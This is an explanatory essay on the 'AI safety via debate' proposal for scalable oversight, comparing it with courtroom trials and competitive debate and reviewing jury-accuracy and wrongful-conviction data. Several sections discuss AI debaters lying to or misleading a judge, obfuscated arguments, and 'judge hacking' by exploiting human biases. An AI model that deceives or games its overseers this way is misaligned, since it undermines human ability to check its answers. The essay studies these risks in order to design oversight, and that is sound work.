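# Courtrooms and debate tournaments as precedents for AI safety via debate

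## AI debate, trials and debate tournaments: how each works

AI safety via debate, or AI debate for short, is a method for training and checking AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at the AI company OpenAI. Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of whether their output is good or bad. Once the output becomes too long or too technical for people to assess, those judgments become unreliable, and a system may learn to produce work that merely looks right. Debate is one proposed solution to this problem, and researchers call the search for solutions scalable oversight.

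Trials and debate tournaments already work roughly like AI debate. Proponents of AI debate cite them as precedents, while critics see them as warnings. In an English or American trial, lawyers for opposing sides argue before jurors who knew nothing of the case beforehand. In competitive debate, students argue for and against a proposition, and a judge decides who wins.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five steps:

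1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever told me the most useful true thing".
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (the game is zero-sum), so neither debater profits from helping the other.

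Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of one system compete many times and the system shifts towards whatever wins. The same technique produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. To save human time, a second model could learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the practice debates. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 2, so no debate has to take place. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, one of several differences from courts that Irving and colleagues listed.

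Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty. The hope is that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and it may be true in some settings and false in others.

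"AI safety via debate" uses a debate about where to go on holiday to explain why it expects a short exchange to be informative. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They could have raised many other points, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and the full case for one destination may take up the whole tree, which is more than anyone could read. The debate follows a single path through it and stops at a claim the judge can check. Because each debater picks the strongest available reply at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't say which opening move is best, but can count the score when two strong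 players have finished. The inference depends on the debaters' skill, because Bob's defeat is only weak evidence against Bali if he overlooked his best reply.

Counting prime numbers gives an exact example of the mechanism. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice answers seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob points out a false count, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

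| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have chosen a different number, but her false total required her to count some non-prime number as prime. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate over about a million numbers would need only twenty halvings. If Alice had answered six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

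Irving and colleagues generalise the example with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater supplies an answer *x* for *H* to check, *H* can also settle problems in NP, which have the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", where *q* is the question. Adding a second debater extends this to problems of the form "there is an *x* such that for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". Each extra turn adds another condition, alternating between "there is" and "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE,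 the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is in PSPACE.

The theorem shows that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if the debaters play perfectly. It does not show that a human is such a judge, or that real debaters play close to perfectly.

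Irving and colleagues themselves questioned how well people would judge debates. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A judge might also lose track of a debate a hundred statements long, even if each statement is easy to check. And some questions require weighing many pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows only one of them.

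Later theoretical work has mostly addressed the other parts. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step alone. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows with the logarithm of the problem's size and is about twenty for an input of a million bits. Like the 2018 theorem, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

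Without that assumption, debate is seriously vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer whose flaw the opponent cannot locate, even when sure that one exists. In the prime example, Bob could work out the true count for every half. If he couldn't, he might be sure that Alice's total was wrong and still not know which half to challenge.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy that lets Bob object when a few errors could overturn Alice's argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 of them do, and the claim is false, then at least 17 of her 66 must fail, and Bob has roughly a one in four chance of hitting a bad paper by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, just one of them may be bad, and Bob might have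 to check them all to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses for relying on such a narrow margin. Bob's chance of finding an error still shrinks with each further level of argument. At one in four per level, it is one in 64 over three levels, so the debate has to run many times. The remedy also covers only questions that Alice can break into parts without such fragility. Like earlier theorists, Li and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that returns a verdict on any small question put to it, so their mathematics doesn't cover how well people answer those questions.

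### An adversarial trial

Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries use adversarial procedure, in which the opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral party decides the case. In a criminal case the parties are the prosecution, acting for the state, and the defendant. In a civil case one person or company sues another. Each side usually has lawyers, who interview witnesses, hire experts and choose what to present, and who owe their loyalty to the client. A defence lawyer may argue for an acquittal while believing the client is guilty, but may not present evidence the lawyer knows is false.

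The prosecution lawyer goes first, calling witnesses and questioning them about their accounts. After each one, the defence lawyer cross-examines, asking questions meant to expose errors, inconsistencies or a motive to lie. The prosecution can then question the witness again to respond to points raised in cross-examination. The defence may call its own witnesses, who are questioned in the same way with the roles reversed. Both sides then give closing speeches.

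In a jury trial, the trial judge rules on points of law and on which evidence the jury may hear. The jurors, often twelve members of the public, decide what happened. Many trials have no jury, and in those the judge does both jobs.

Courts keep some evidence from the jury. They often exclude hearsay, a second-hand report of what somebody said outside the courtroom, and material more likely to inflame jurors than to inform them. American courts also exclude much evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. By design, then, a jury decides on less information than the lawyers have.

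A trial's verdict depends on a standard of proof. To convict, jurors must find guilt proved beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal need not mean that they thought the defendant innocent. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The criminal standard deliberately favours the defendant, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than freeing a guilty one. In the 2018 debate game, the judge picks whichever debater did better, and the rule favours neither side.

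Inquisitorial procedure puts an official in charge of finding the evidence. In France, the usual example, an investigating judge in serious cases questions witnesses, commissions experts and compiles a file on the points for and against the suspect. At trial, the presiding judge, who has read the file, leads the questioning. Lawyers still argue for their clients, but they have far less control over what the court sees.

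### A policy debate round

Policy debate is an American form of competitive debate in which two teams of two argue over a resolution that proposes a change of policy. Schools across the country debate the same resolution for a whole season. The affirmative team supports the resolution with a specific plan, and the negative team opposes it. Debaters argue both sides, whatever they believe. A tournament has four to eight rounds, and a team that is affirmative in one round is negative in the next (Smelko and Smelko, *Debate 101*, 2013).

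Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026), each of the four debaters gives an eight-minute constructive speech, which builds the team's case, and then answers an opponent's questions for three minutes. Four five-minute rebuttals follow, and each team has eight minutes of preparation time to use between speeches. The affirmative team speaks first and last because it carries the burden of proof, which Smelko and Smelko compare to a prosecutor's. Most of the evidence consists of quotations, known as cards, from published sources. The association forbids debaters to alter a quotation in a way that changes its author's conclusion, for instance by deleting the word "not".

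New issues belong in the constructive speeches. According to Snider's *A Policy Debate*, a speech-by-speech outline for students, each team's second constructive is its last chance to raise one, and in the closing rebuttals the debaters select the issues they are winning and explain why those outweigh the rest.

By convention, tournament judges treat an argument that the other side doesn't answer as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, says they should accept such a "dropped" argument as valid even if they personally disagree with it, since correcting a mistake is the opposing team's job. Leagues differ on how strictly to apply this. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025), written for a Christian debate league, says a team can leave a minor argument unanswered without necessarily losing the round if a more important argument outweighs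 it.

Where the convention is strict, teams benefit from making more arguments. If a team makes ten arguments in eight minutes, its opponents have to find ten answers. The second negative constructive and the first negative rebuttal are also separated only by a questioning period, so the affirmative team has five minutes to reply to thirteen minutes of argument. Many experienced debaters respond by talking so fast that an untrained listener can barely follow. They call this spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading".

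### How to test an analogy

Arguments from courts or tournaments to AI debate are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In the proponents' version, the source is a trial or a debate round, the target is AI debate, and the further feature is that a poorly informed judge who hears both sides tends to reach the right answer.

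An argument from analogy can't be judged well by counting resemblances, because some count against the conclusion and others have no bearing on it. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it now resembles Antarctica more closely. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet is the better candidate.

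The strength of an analogy depends on why the source has the feature in question. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the one being inferred, and she rejected an analogy if an essential part of that link was missing from the target. For example, physicists had long modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. Paul Bartha later made the test more flexible. The person making the argument first states the connection that holds in the source, which may be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. A critic then looks for a critical disanalogy, a difference that breaks that connection.

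Trials may reach the truth, when they do, because each side has both the motive and the means to expose the other's errors. If so, it hardly matters that AI debaters are software, but a debater that cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument is a serious problem, because it lacks the means to expose the error. Trials may instead work mainly because evidence such as fingerprints and bank records exists independently of anything the lawyers claim. If so, an AI debate would lack the main thing that makes trials work whenever the judge can check nothing outside the debate.

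Critics who cite a courtroom failure as evidence against AI debate also have to show that its cause could arise in AI debate. A wrongful conviction counts against AI debate if it happened because jurors believed a confident liar, since a human judge of AI debaters could make the same mistake. It counts for much less if it happened because the defence lawyer had no money to investigate, and the AI debaters are equally matched copies of one system.

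## What proponents and critics have claimed from courts and competitive debate

Courts and tournaments play a small part in the original case for AI debate. In 2018 Irving and colleagues based their optimism mainly on the complexity theorem and on small experiments with images. They discussed human precedents in one four-paragraph section, mostly to explain how AI debate should differ from them.

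Irving and colleagues make the positive case in three sentences. They call adversarial debates between people "a useful analogy" for AI debate, note that legal arguments include experts explaining details to judges or juries who lack the expertise, and suggest that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth would help researchers design AI debates. They cite no research on courts, and their only source on competitive debate is an episode of the American radio programme *Radiolab*.

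Irving and colleagues claim only that experts address a layperson in both courts and AI debate. They leave open how often the layperson decides correctly, and they don't say which experts they mean. Lawyers are experts on the case and argue for their client. Expert witnesses, such as doctors and engineers, know the science and swear to tell the truth, though one side usually pays them. An AI debater does both jobs, because it supplies the technical knowledge and wins or loses by the verdict.

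### How AI debate was meant to differ

In a trial or a tournament round, the two sides hold opposing positions before anyone speaks, so one of them may have to argue for something false. AI debaters choose their own answers, so Irving and colleagues thought developers wouldn't have to define in advance what counts as fooling the judge, and wouldn't be deliberately training a system to deceive. Judges could also penalise a debater if its opponent catches it misleading them, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered.

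Debaters have this freedom only at the start. Once Alice has given a wrong answer, she can win only by defending it. In the holiday example, Alice might respond to Bob's case for Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii. Under the 2018 rules she should lose, because Bali was a good enough rebuttal to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. The philosopher Amanda Askell, then working with Irving at OpenAI, made the same point in a 2018 talk, describing AI debate as "quite dissimilar from a lot of human debates", in which people explore a question and adjust their answers.

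Halfway through a debate, an AI debater that has given a wrong answer has a reason to keep defending it, much like a lawyer with a bad case. Irving and colleagues considered using a separate agent for every turn, so that the seventh speaker would have no reason to defend a misstatement by the second. But the judge would then have to score each statement on its own, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

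If wrong answers usually lose, training over many debates should teach the system to open with right ones. In court, defence lawyers can't make a similar adjustment by representing only innocent people, because guilty defendants need lawyers too.

The training method lets debaters choose what to argue, but in their experiments Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They did this partly because two people left to choose might both tell the truth out of habit. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should learn it. The design makes sense, but it makes experiments of this kind resemble trials and tournament rounds more closely than the training method does.

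Another difference is that a team in competitive debate may lose on opposing arguments it ignores, while a debater in the 2018 game needs to expose only one flaw, however many arguments the opponent has made. Without this rule, a short debate couldn't stand in for the whole tree of arguments. The rule also removes the main reward for spreading, because each weak argument gives the opponent another flaw to expose.

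Human judges may not find it natural to follow the rule that one misleading point loses the debate. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. The judge should decide against Bob but may still believe the powerful point. The rule also fits badly where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in many criminal trials. Discrediting one of six witnesses doesn't show that the other five are wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has claimed too much confidence in it. They wanted experiments before trusting this, because people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

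AI debate also needs debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play ensures this by using the same system on both sides. Courts have no equivalent, and a defendant's lawyer may be much better or worse than the prosecutor. Even equal debaters might gain or lose by speaking first. Irving and colleagues suggest correcting for this with simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or a points bonus like the one the second player gets in Go.

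### People in place of AI debaters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell asked social scientists to help test the human side of AI safety via debate. Whether debate works depends on how well people judge, but the language models of the time couldn't hold a serious debate for anyone to judge. Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead. Researchers who study how people use computers have long run similar "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. In the debate experiments, however, the judges would know that the debaters were people.

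The experiments were meant to find out whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Testing random volunteers wouldn't settle this, because the liars might lose only through lack of practice. Irving and Askell therefore wanted skilled dishonest debaters, but they worried that most subject experts have no training in building a false but consistent story. They named law, politics and philosophy as possible exceptions, so their most specific use of lawyers is as people who might be good at misleading a judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that researchers later hired half of New York University's debate team for their experiments.

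Otherwise law appears only in passing, as in a list of relevant academic fields. Irving and Askell instead develop forecasting at length as a precedent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, improve with practice, and do better still in teams. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

They asked social scientists seven questions. How well do people judge debates without training? Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another? Can people learn to judge better? Which kinds of question do people answer best? Would restrictions on the debaters, such as requiring a calm, factual style, make debates easier to judge? Do groups judge better than individuals?

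They cite Condorcet's jury theorem on the last question, a result about majority votes that doesn't depend on anything that happens in court. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 75 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption here, because a dishonest debater who exploits a bias that most people share will mislead the judges together, and adding more judges won't help much.

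Irving and Askell suspected that debate has a similar threshold. A judge who willingly corrects a bias once someone points it out could reach better verdicts than anyone could alone, but if judges welcome arguments that flatter the bias, training would produce debaters who supply them. Irving and Askell didn't know which side of the threshold most people fall on. Researchers have an advantage over courts because they can train judges and dismiss those who perform badly, whereas courts draw from the public and don't test how well jurors detect falsehoods.

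Irving and Askell also acknowledged that results from human debaters might not carry over to AI. Human liars may give themselves away through tone of voice or by taking longer to answer, and an AI system might do neither. Showing judges a written transcript removes some of these clues. Jurors watch witnesses speak, so a jury's success at spotting liars might be weak evidence about AI debate. Irving and Askell thought a finding that one debate format is reliably better than another was more likely to hold for future AI systems than a finding, held with 90 per cent confidence, that a particular format favours the truth.

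In one of the informal debates between experts that Irving and his colleagues ran, a lay judge misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving said he had concluded that keeping the judge silent, as in the 2018 design, was a mistake. He argued that judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think, so that debaters can correct misunderstandings. Filan worried that this would also help a debater manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe if the only protection against a strong, malicious debater was its poor understanding of the judge.

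Irving didn't mention courts or tournaments in the interview, but his revision has the judge question the debaters, which makes AI debate less like a jury trial or a tournament. Jurors and tournament judges mostly listen in silence. A judge who asks questions is more like the presiding judge in a French trial.

### Borrowing the rules of evidence

The most concrete proposal for using a human precedent, made in 2020, draws on evidence law, the rules about what a court may hear. Its author preferred courts to parliaments and election debates as a model because trials place more limits on participants and are more seriously intended to find the truth.

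American federal courts begin with a generous rule. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, and courts generally admit relevant evidence. Most of the remaining rules are exceptions, many of which guard against mistakes that jurors are likely to make:

- Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudicing, confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.
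- The rule on character evidence generally stops a lawyer from arguing that a person has a violent character and so must have committed this assault.
- Other rules limit hearsay, and how far lawyers can use a witness's criminal record or religious beliefs to attack the witness's credibility.

The 2020 proposal treats these rules as a record of which arguments tend to mislead people. Developers could train AI debaters to avoid such arguments, or a mediator could remove them before the judge sees the debate.

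One commenter asked why anyone should think the rules of evidence had evolved towards truth. They might have evolved to serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. The author replied that the federal rules name truth as a goal and that their low bar for relevance fits it. The legal system mostly pursues its other aims elsewhere, for example through time limits on lawsuits and the high standard of proof in criminal cases. A few evidence rules do sacrifice truth, such as the one that keeps lawyer-client conversations private, but courts interpret those narrowly.

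The reply is persuasive about what the rules are for, but it doesn't address the commenter's other doubt, whether the people who wrote the rules knew what misleads a jury. Settling that doubt would take experiments comparing verdicts with and without a given rule.

Courts also developed these rules to decide what particular people did on particular occasions. The ban on character evidence is of little use in a debate about whether a bridge design is safe. A strict hearsay rule could do harm by stopping a debater from quoting a published study whose authors aren't there to answer questions. Courts allow many exceptions to the rule, and policy debaters build most of their cases from this kind of quotation.

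Rule 403 would be the most useful rule to copy and the hardest to apply. A trial judge usually understands as well as the lawyers do why a gruesome photograph might sway a jury. But a mediator in an AI debate would have to recognise which of a more capable system's arguments are misleading, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. Rules that a simple program can enforce are easier to borrow. For example, software can enforce the tournament ban on altering quotations by comparing each quotation with its source.

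### Human argument as a warning

Critics can cite the same precedents against AI debate. Courts convict innocent people, as American records of exonerations show, and in 2026 former competitive debaters argued over whether tournament rounds reward tactics at the expense of truth. In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he used to think AI debate was impractical because debates between people aren't very good at reaching the truth. He had since come to find the comparison misleading.

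Ngo's reason was that human debaters aren't skilled enough for one line of argument to stand in for all the others. People also make small mistakes constantly, so debaters are seldom punished severely for them, and the errors can build up. Ngo expected very capable AI debaters to make few accidental errors, which would let a judge treat even a small false statement as a probable lie and decide the debate on it. An honest debater might still lose through an accidental mistake, but developers can run a debate many times. He thought a closer human comparison would be a debate where each side could consult a large team of experts before every argument.

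This answers the objection only if the debaters can find each other's errors, which obfuscated arguments may prevent. Ngo discussed that problem and suggested letting debaters make testable predictions. In his rough account of intellectual history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they also began testing predictions. If he is right, AI debaters will need a way to bring in evidence from outside the debate.

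Tyre (2022), in *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, looked beyond courts and tournaments to public discourse. Tyre was writing up a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about AI debate's assumption that as debaters grow more skilled, their best strategy becomes making valid arguments for true conclusions. Public discourse seems to be a counterexample, because simple falsehoods often spread more easily than complicated truths. Tyre's example is the argument that the law should set a minimum wage because people who work hard deserve a living wage. Tyre thinks this argument fails but that a convincing rebuttal might need a slim textbook on supply and demand. The example is contentious because economists disagree about minimum wages, but many true explanations are longer than the false ones they compete with.

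A long explanation also gives a dishonest opponent more steps to attack. One commenter replied that it should, because longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step argument has about a 60 per cent chance of being entirely right. But Tyre was worried about long arguments that are correct. The structure of the 2018 game offers a better answer, since the honest debater doesn't have to present the full explanation. It can attack one claim in the opponent's simple argument, and if the opponent attacks a step in the honest debater's reasoning, it has to defend only that step. The outcome then depends on whether the judge can assess the disputed step correctly.

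Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, attributed perhaps half the trouble with public discourse to social goals that distract people from the facts. A trained and paid judge might have fewer such distractions. McCluskey still didn't find AI debate promising in its default form, though he saw plenty of room to improve it.

Tyre also compared debate to an efficient market, where competition pushes the price of a good down to the cost of producing one more. A seller who charges more loses customers to a rival, much as a debater who makes a weak argument loses to an opponent with a better one. But suppose people consistently expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they actually get. Competition still brings the price down to cost, but people buy too many lollipops. Similarly, competition between debaters would produce the arguments that best persuade the judge, and a biased judge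 may find false arguments more persuasive than true ones. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system learns to win by exploiting a judge's habits or errors instead of by giving better answers. This problem made Tyre pessimistic about AI debate, though according to the post, Tyre had thought about it for only a few minutes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had put a similar argument in mathematical form in a comment on Ngo's essay. Imagine a system that writes sentences for a person to score. Each score *U* is the sum of the sentence's real value *V* and the person's error *D*. If *V* and *D* vary independently around zero in a bell curve, then a sentence with score *u* has an expected value of

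*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a sentence that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance, a sentence that scores 11 has an expected value of only 1.

Even then, high-scoring sentences are better than average. Yudkowsky expected the real situation to be worse, because people misjudge some kinds of sentence much more than others, and a powerful search will find those kinds. Early search engines ranked pages by how often they contained a keyword, which worked until advertisers filled their pages with popular keywords. Yudkowsky argued that human judgement evolved to cope with persuasion by other humans and would fail against a much stronger persuader. On this view, a good record in court would offer little reassurance about AI debate, because no jury has faced a lawyer far more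 capable than any human.

Yudkowsky's imagined system has no opponent, so his model describes consultancy better than debate. It extends to debate only if the opponent can't expose the error or the judge won't accept the correction. Ngo agreed with the argument and hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments before their judgement failed. He thought that might be enough for AI systems to help find a more lasting solution, though he had no strong view on whether the hope was justified. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that arguing is as fair a game as Go, where no move can change the layout of the board. He could imagine changing his mind after watching debates between "superhuman litigators", but called that a very high bar.

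### Five separate claims

These texts contain five different claims about human precedents. Each needs its own evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

1. Lay judges can decide correctly between experts. Irving and colleagues implied this when they mentioned juries, but they offered no figures. Testing it requires cases in which researchers know the right answer independently of the verdict. A high rate of correct verdicts wouldn't be enough, since strong physical evidence could produce it whatever the advocates said.

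2. An opponent exposes falsehoods better than a lone adviser does. This is the claim AI debate most needs, and testing it requires a comparison with consultancy or something like it. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. A weak opponent could therefore make a bad answer look well tested.

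3. Developers can borrow rules from courts and tournaments. A rule could be worth copying even if courts often get the answer wrong, provided that they would do worse without it. Equally, a rule that helps a jury might do nothing for AI debate, so each one needs a trial of its own.

4. Studying debates between people can improve AI debate. The proponents' texts support this claim most directly. It doesn't require human debates to reach the truth, because a failure can also show designers what to change. It does require the findings to hold when AI systems replace the human debaters.

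5. The failures of human debates will recur in AI debate. Failures that come from unequal lawyers or careless debaters may not, since self-play matches the debaters and training can make them more careful. Failures that come from the judge are harder to escape. The judge may still be a person with ordinary human biases, and the debaters may be much better at finding those biases than any lawyer.

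## Court records: wrongful convictions and the effect of the lawyer

Courts sometimes convict innocent people. By December 2025 the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of convicted people whom the authorities later cleared, listed 3,754 cases since 1989. Together they had lost more than 34,924 years. The number of innocent people who were convicted but never cleared is much harder to find out, because courts don't know which of the defendants they convict are innocent.

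### Death sentences

Dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions understates the rate of wrongful conviction, because nearly all the known exonerations came from murder and rape cases, and hardly anyone re-examines convictions for crimes such as car theft and tax evasion. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, used this calculation to put the error rate at 0.027 per cent, a claim that Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*.

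Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine them more thoroughly than any other sentences. Death sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12 per cent of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review most of their cases repeatedly. This effort drops if a court reduces the sentence to life imprisonment, and prisoners who had left death row were only about an eighth as likely to be exonerated as those still on it.

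American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that led to their exoneration. This figure underestimates the rate of false convictions because exonerations took about ten years on average, and some prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two. Many others had left death row and lost their lawyers' attention.

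To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates how many patients will die of a disease within a given time even though some leave the study early. Here exoneration takes the place of death, and prisoners count as leaving the study once they no longer face execution. For each point after conviction, the researchers calculated the share of prisoners still facing execution who were exonerated at that point, then combined those shares. They estimated that 4.1 per cent would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution for 21.4 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent.

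The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row would, had they stayed, have been exonerated at the same rate as those who did stay. Gross and colleagues doubt this, because doubts about guilt are one reason a court or governor reduces a death sentence. They expect a smaller share of innocent people among executed prisoners and a larger share among resentenced prisoners, who were nearly three times as numerous. Even if none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate stays slightly above 4 per cent. It falls to 3.3 per cent if one in five exonerated prisoners was guilty. But the estimate also assumes that every innocent prisoner would be exonerated within 21.4 years. This is optimistic and tends to make the estimate too low, so Gross and colleagues consider 4.1 per cent conservative.

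Nobody can extend the figure to other crimes. False convictions may be more common for murder, because police and prosecutors are more willing to pursue a weak case when someone has died, but no data show whether this is true. In December 2025, the Death Penalty Information Center, which keeps the list that Gross and colleagues used, counted the 202nd exoneration from death row since 1973.

### The risk to an innocent defendant

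Even if only 4 per cent of convicted people are innocent, an innocent defendant's chance of conviction could be far higher than 4 per cent. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people, of whom 900 are guilty, and convicts 95 per cent of the guilty and 30 per cent of the innocent. It would convict 855 guilty people and 30 innocent people, so about 3.4 per cent of those convicted would be innocent.

| | Defendants | Convicted | Acquitted |
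|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Innocent | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 885 | 115 |

Only 30 of the 885 convicted people, or about 3.4 per cent, are innocent, although the court convicts almost a third of innocent defendants. The share is low mainly because the police and prosecutors rarely charged the wrong person. Even if the court convicted everybody, only 10 per cent of those convicted would be innocent. If half the defendants were innocent, the court in the table would convict 475 guilty people and 150 innocent ones, so 24 per cent of those convicted would be innocent.

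Accuracy figures can also make AI debate look more reliable than it is. If a system's first answer is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always accepts it will be right just as often without ever catching an error. A useful test has to measure how often the judge rejects wrong answers.

### When the trial judge and the jury disagree

Nobody knows the right verdict in most trials, but a second opinion on the same case gives some idea of how often juries err. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 American jury trials how they would have decided without a jury. The National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, asked judges the same question in 290 criminal trials in 2000 and 2001. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, reports that judges and juries agreed at essentially the same rate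 in these trials as in Kalven and Zeisel's.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) uses both sets of data to estimate how often juries are right. In trials where the jury reached a verdict, the judge agreed with it 80 per cent of the time in the older data and 77 per cent in the newer. Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62 per cent of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated.

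In the simplest version of Spencer's method, the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 77 per cent gives a *p* of about 0.87, so the jury gets roughly one case in eight wrong. Spencer argues that the true accuracy is probably lower. The judge and the jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both, and their shared mistake then raises the estimate of accuracy. Judges may also be right more often than juries. If the gap is ten percentage points, the same agreement rate implies that juries are right only 82 per cent of the time.

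Spencer also fitted a fuller model to the 290 newer trials, using the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. One version estimated that 28 per cent of the defendants were not guilty. In that version, juries convicted 25 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14 per cent of the guilty, while judges would have convicted 37 per cent of those not guilty and acquitted 2 per cent of the guilty. For 1,000 defendants, that works out as follows.

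| Who decides | Innocent people convicted (of 280) | Guilty people acquitted (of 720) | Innocent share of those convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 70 | 101 | 10% |
| Trial judge | 104 | 14 | 13% |

As in the invented court, the risk to an innocent defendant is much higher than the share of convicted people who are innocent. The estimates are rough. The 25 per cent figure has a standard error of seven percentage points, and the difference between judges and juries in convicting the innocent could be due to chance. The researchers did not choose the four places where the trials were held at random, and two were included because juries there often failed to agree. The model may also count some guilty defendants as innocent because judge and jury both found the proof too weak, and it does not account for strong evidence that misleads them both.

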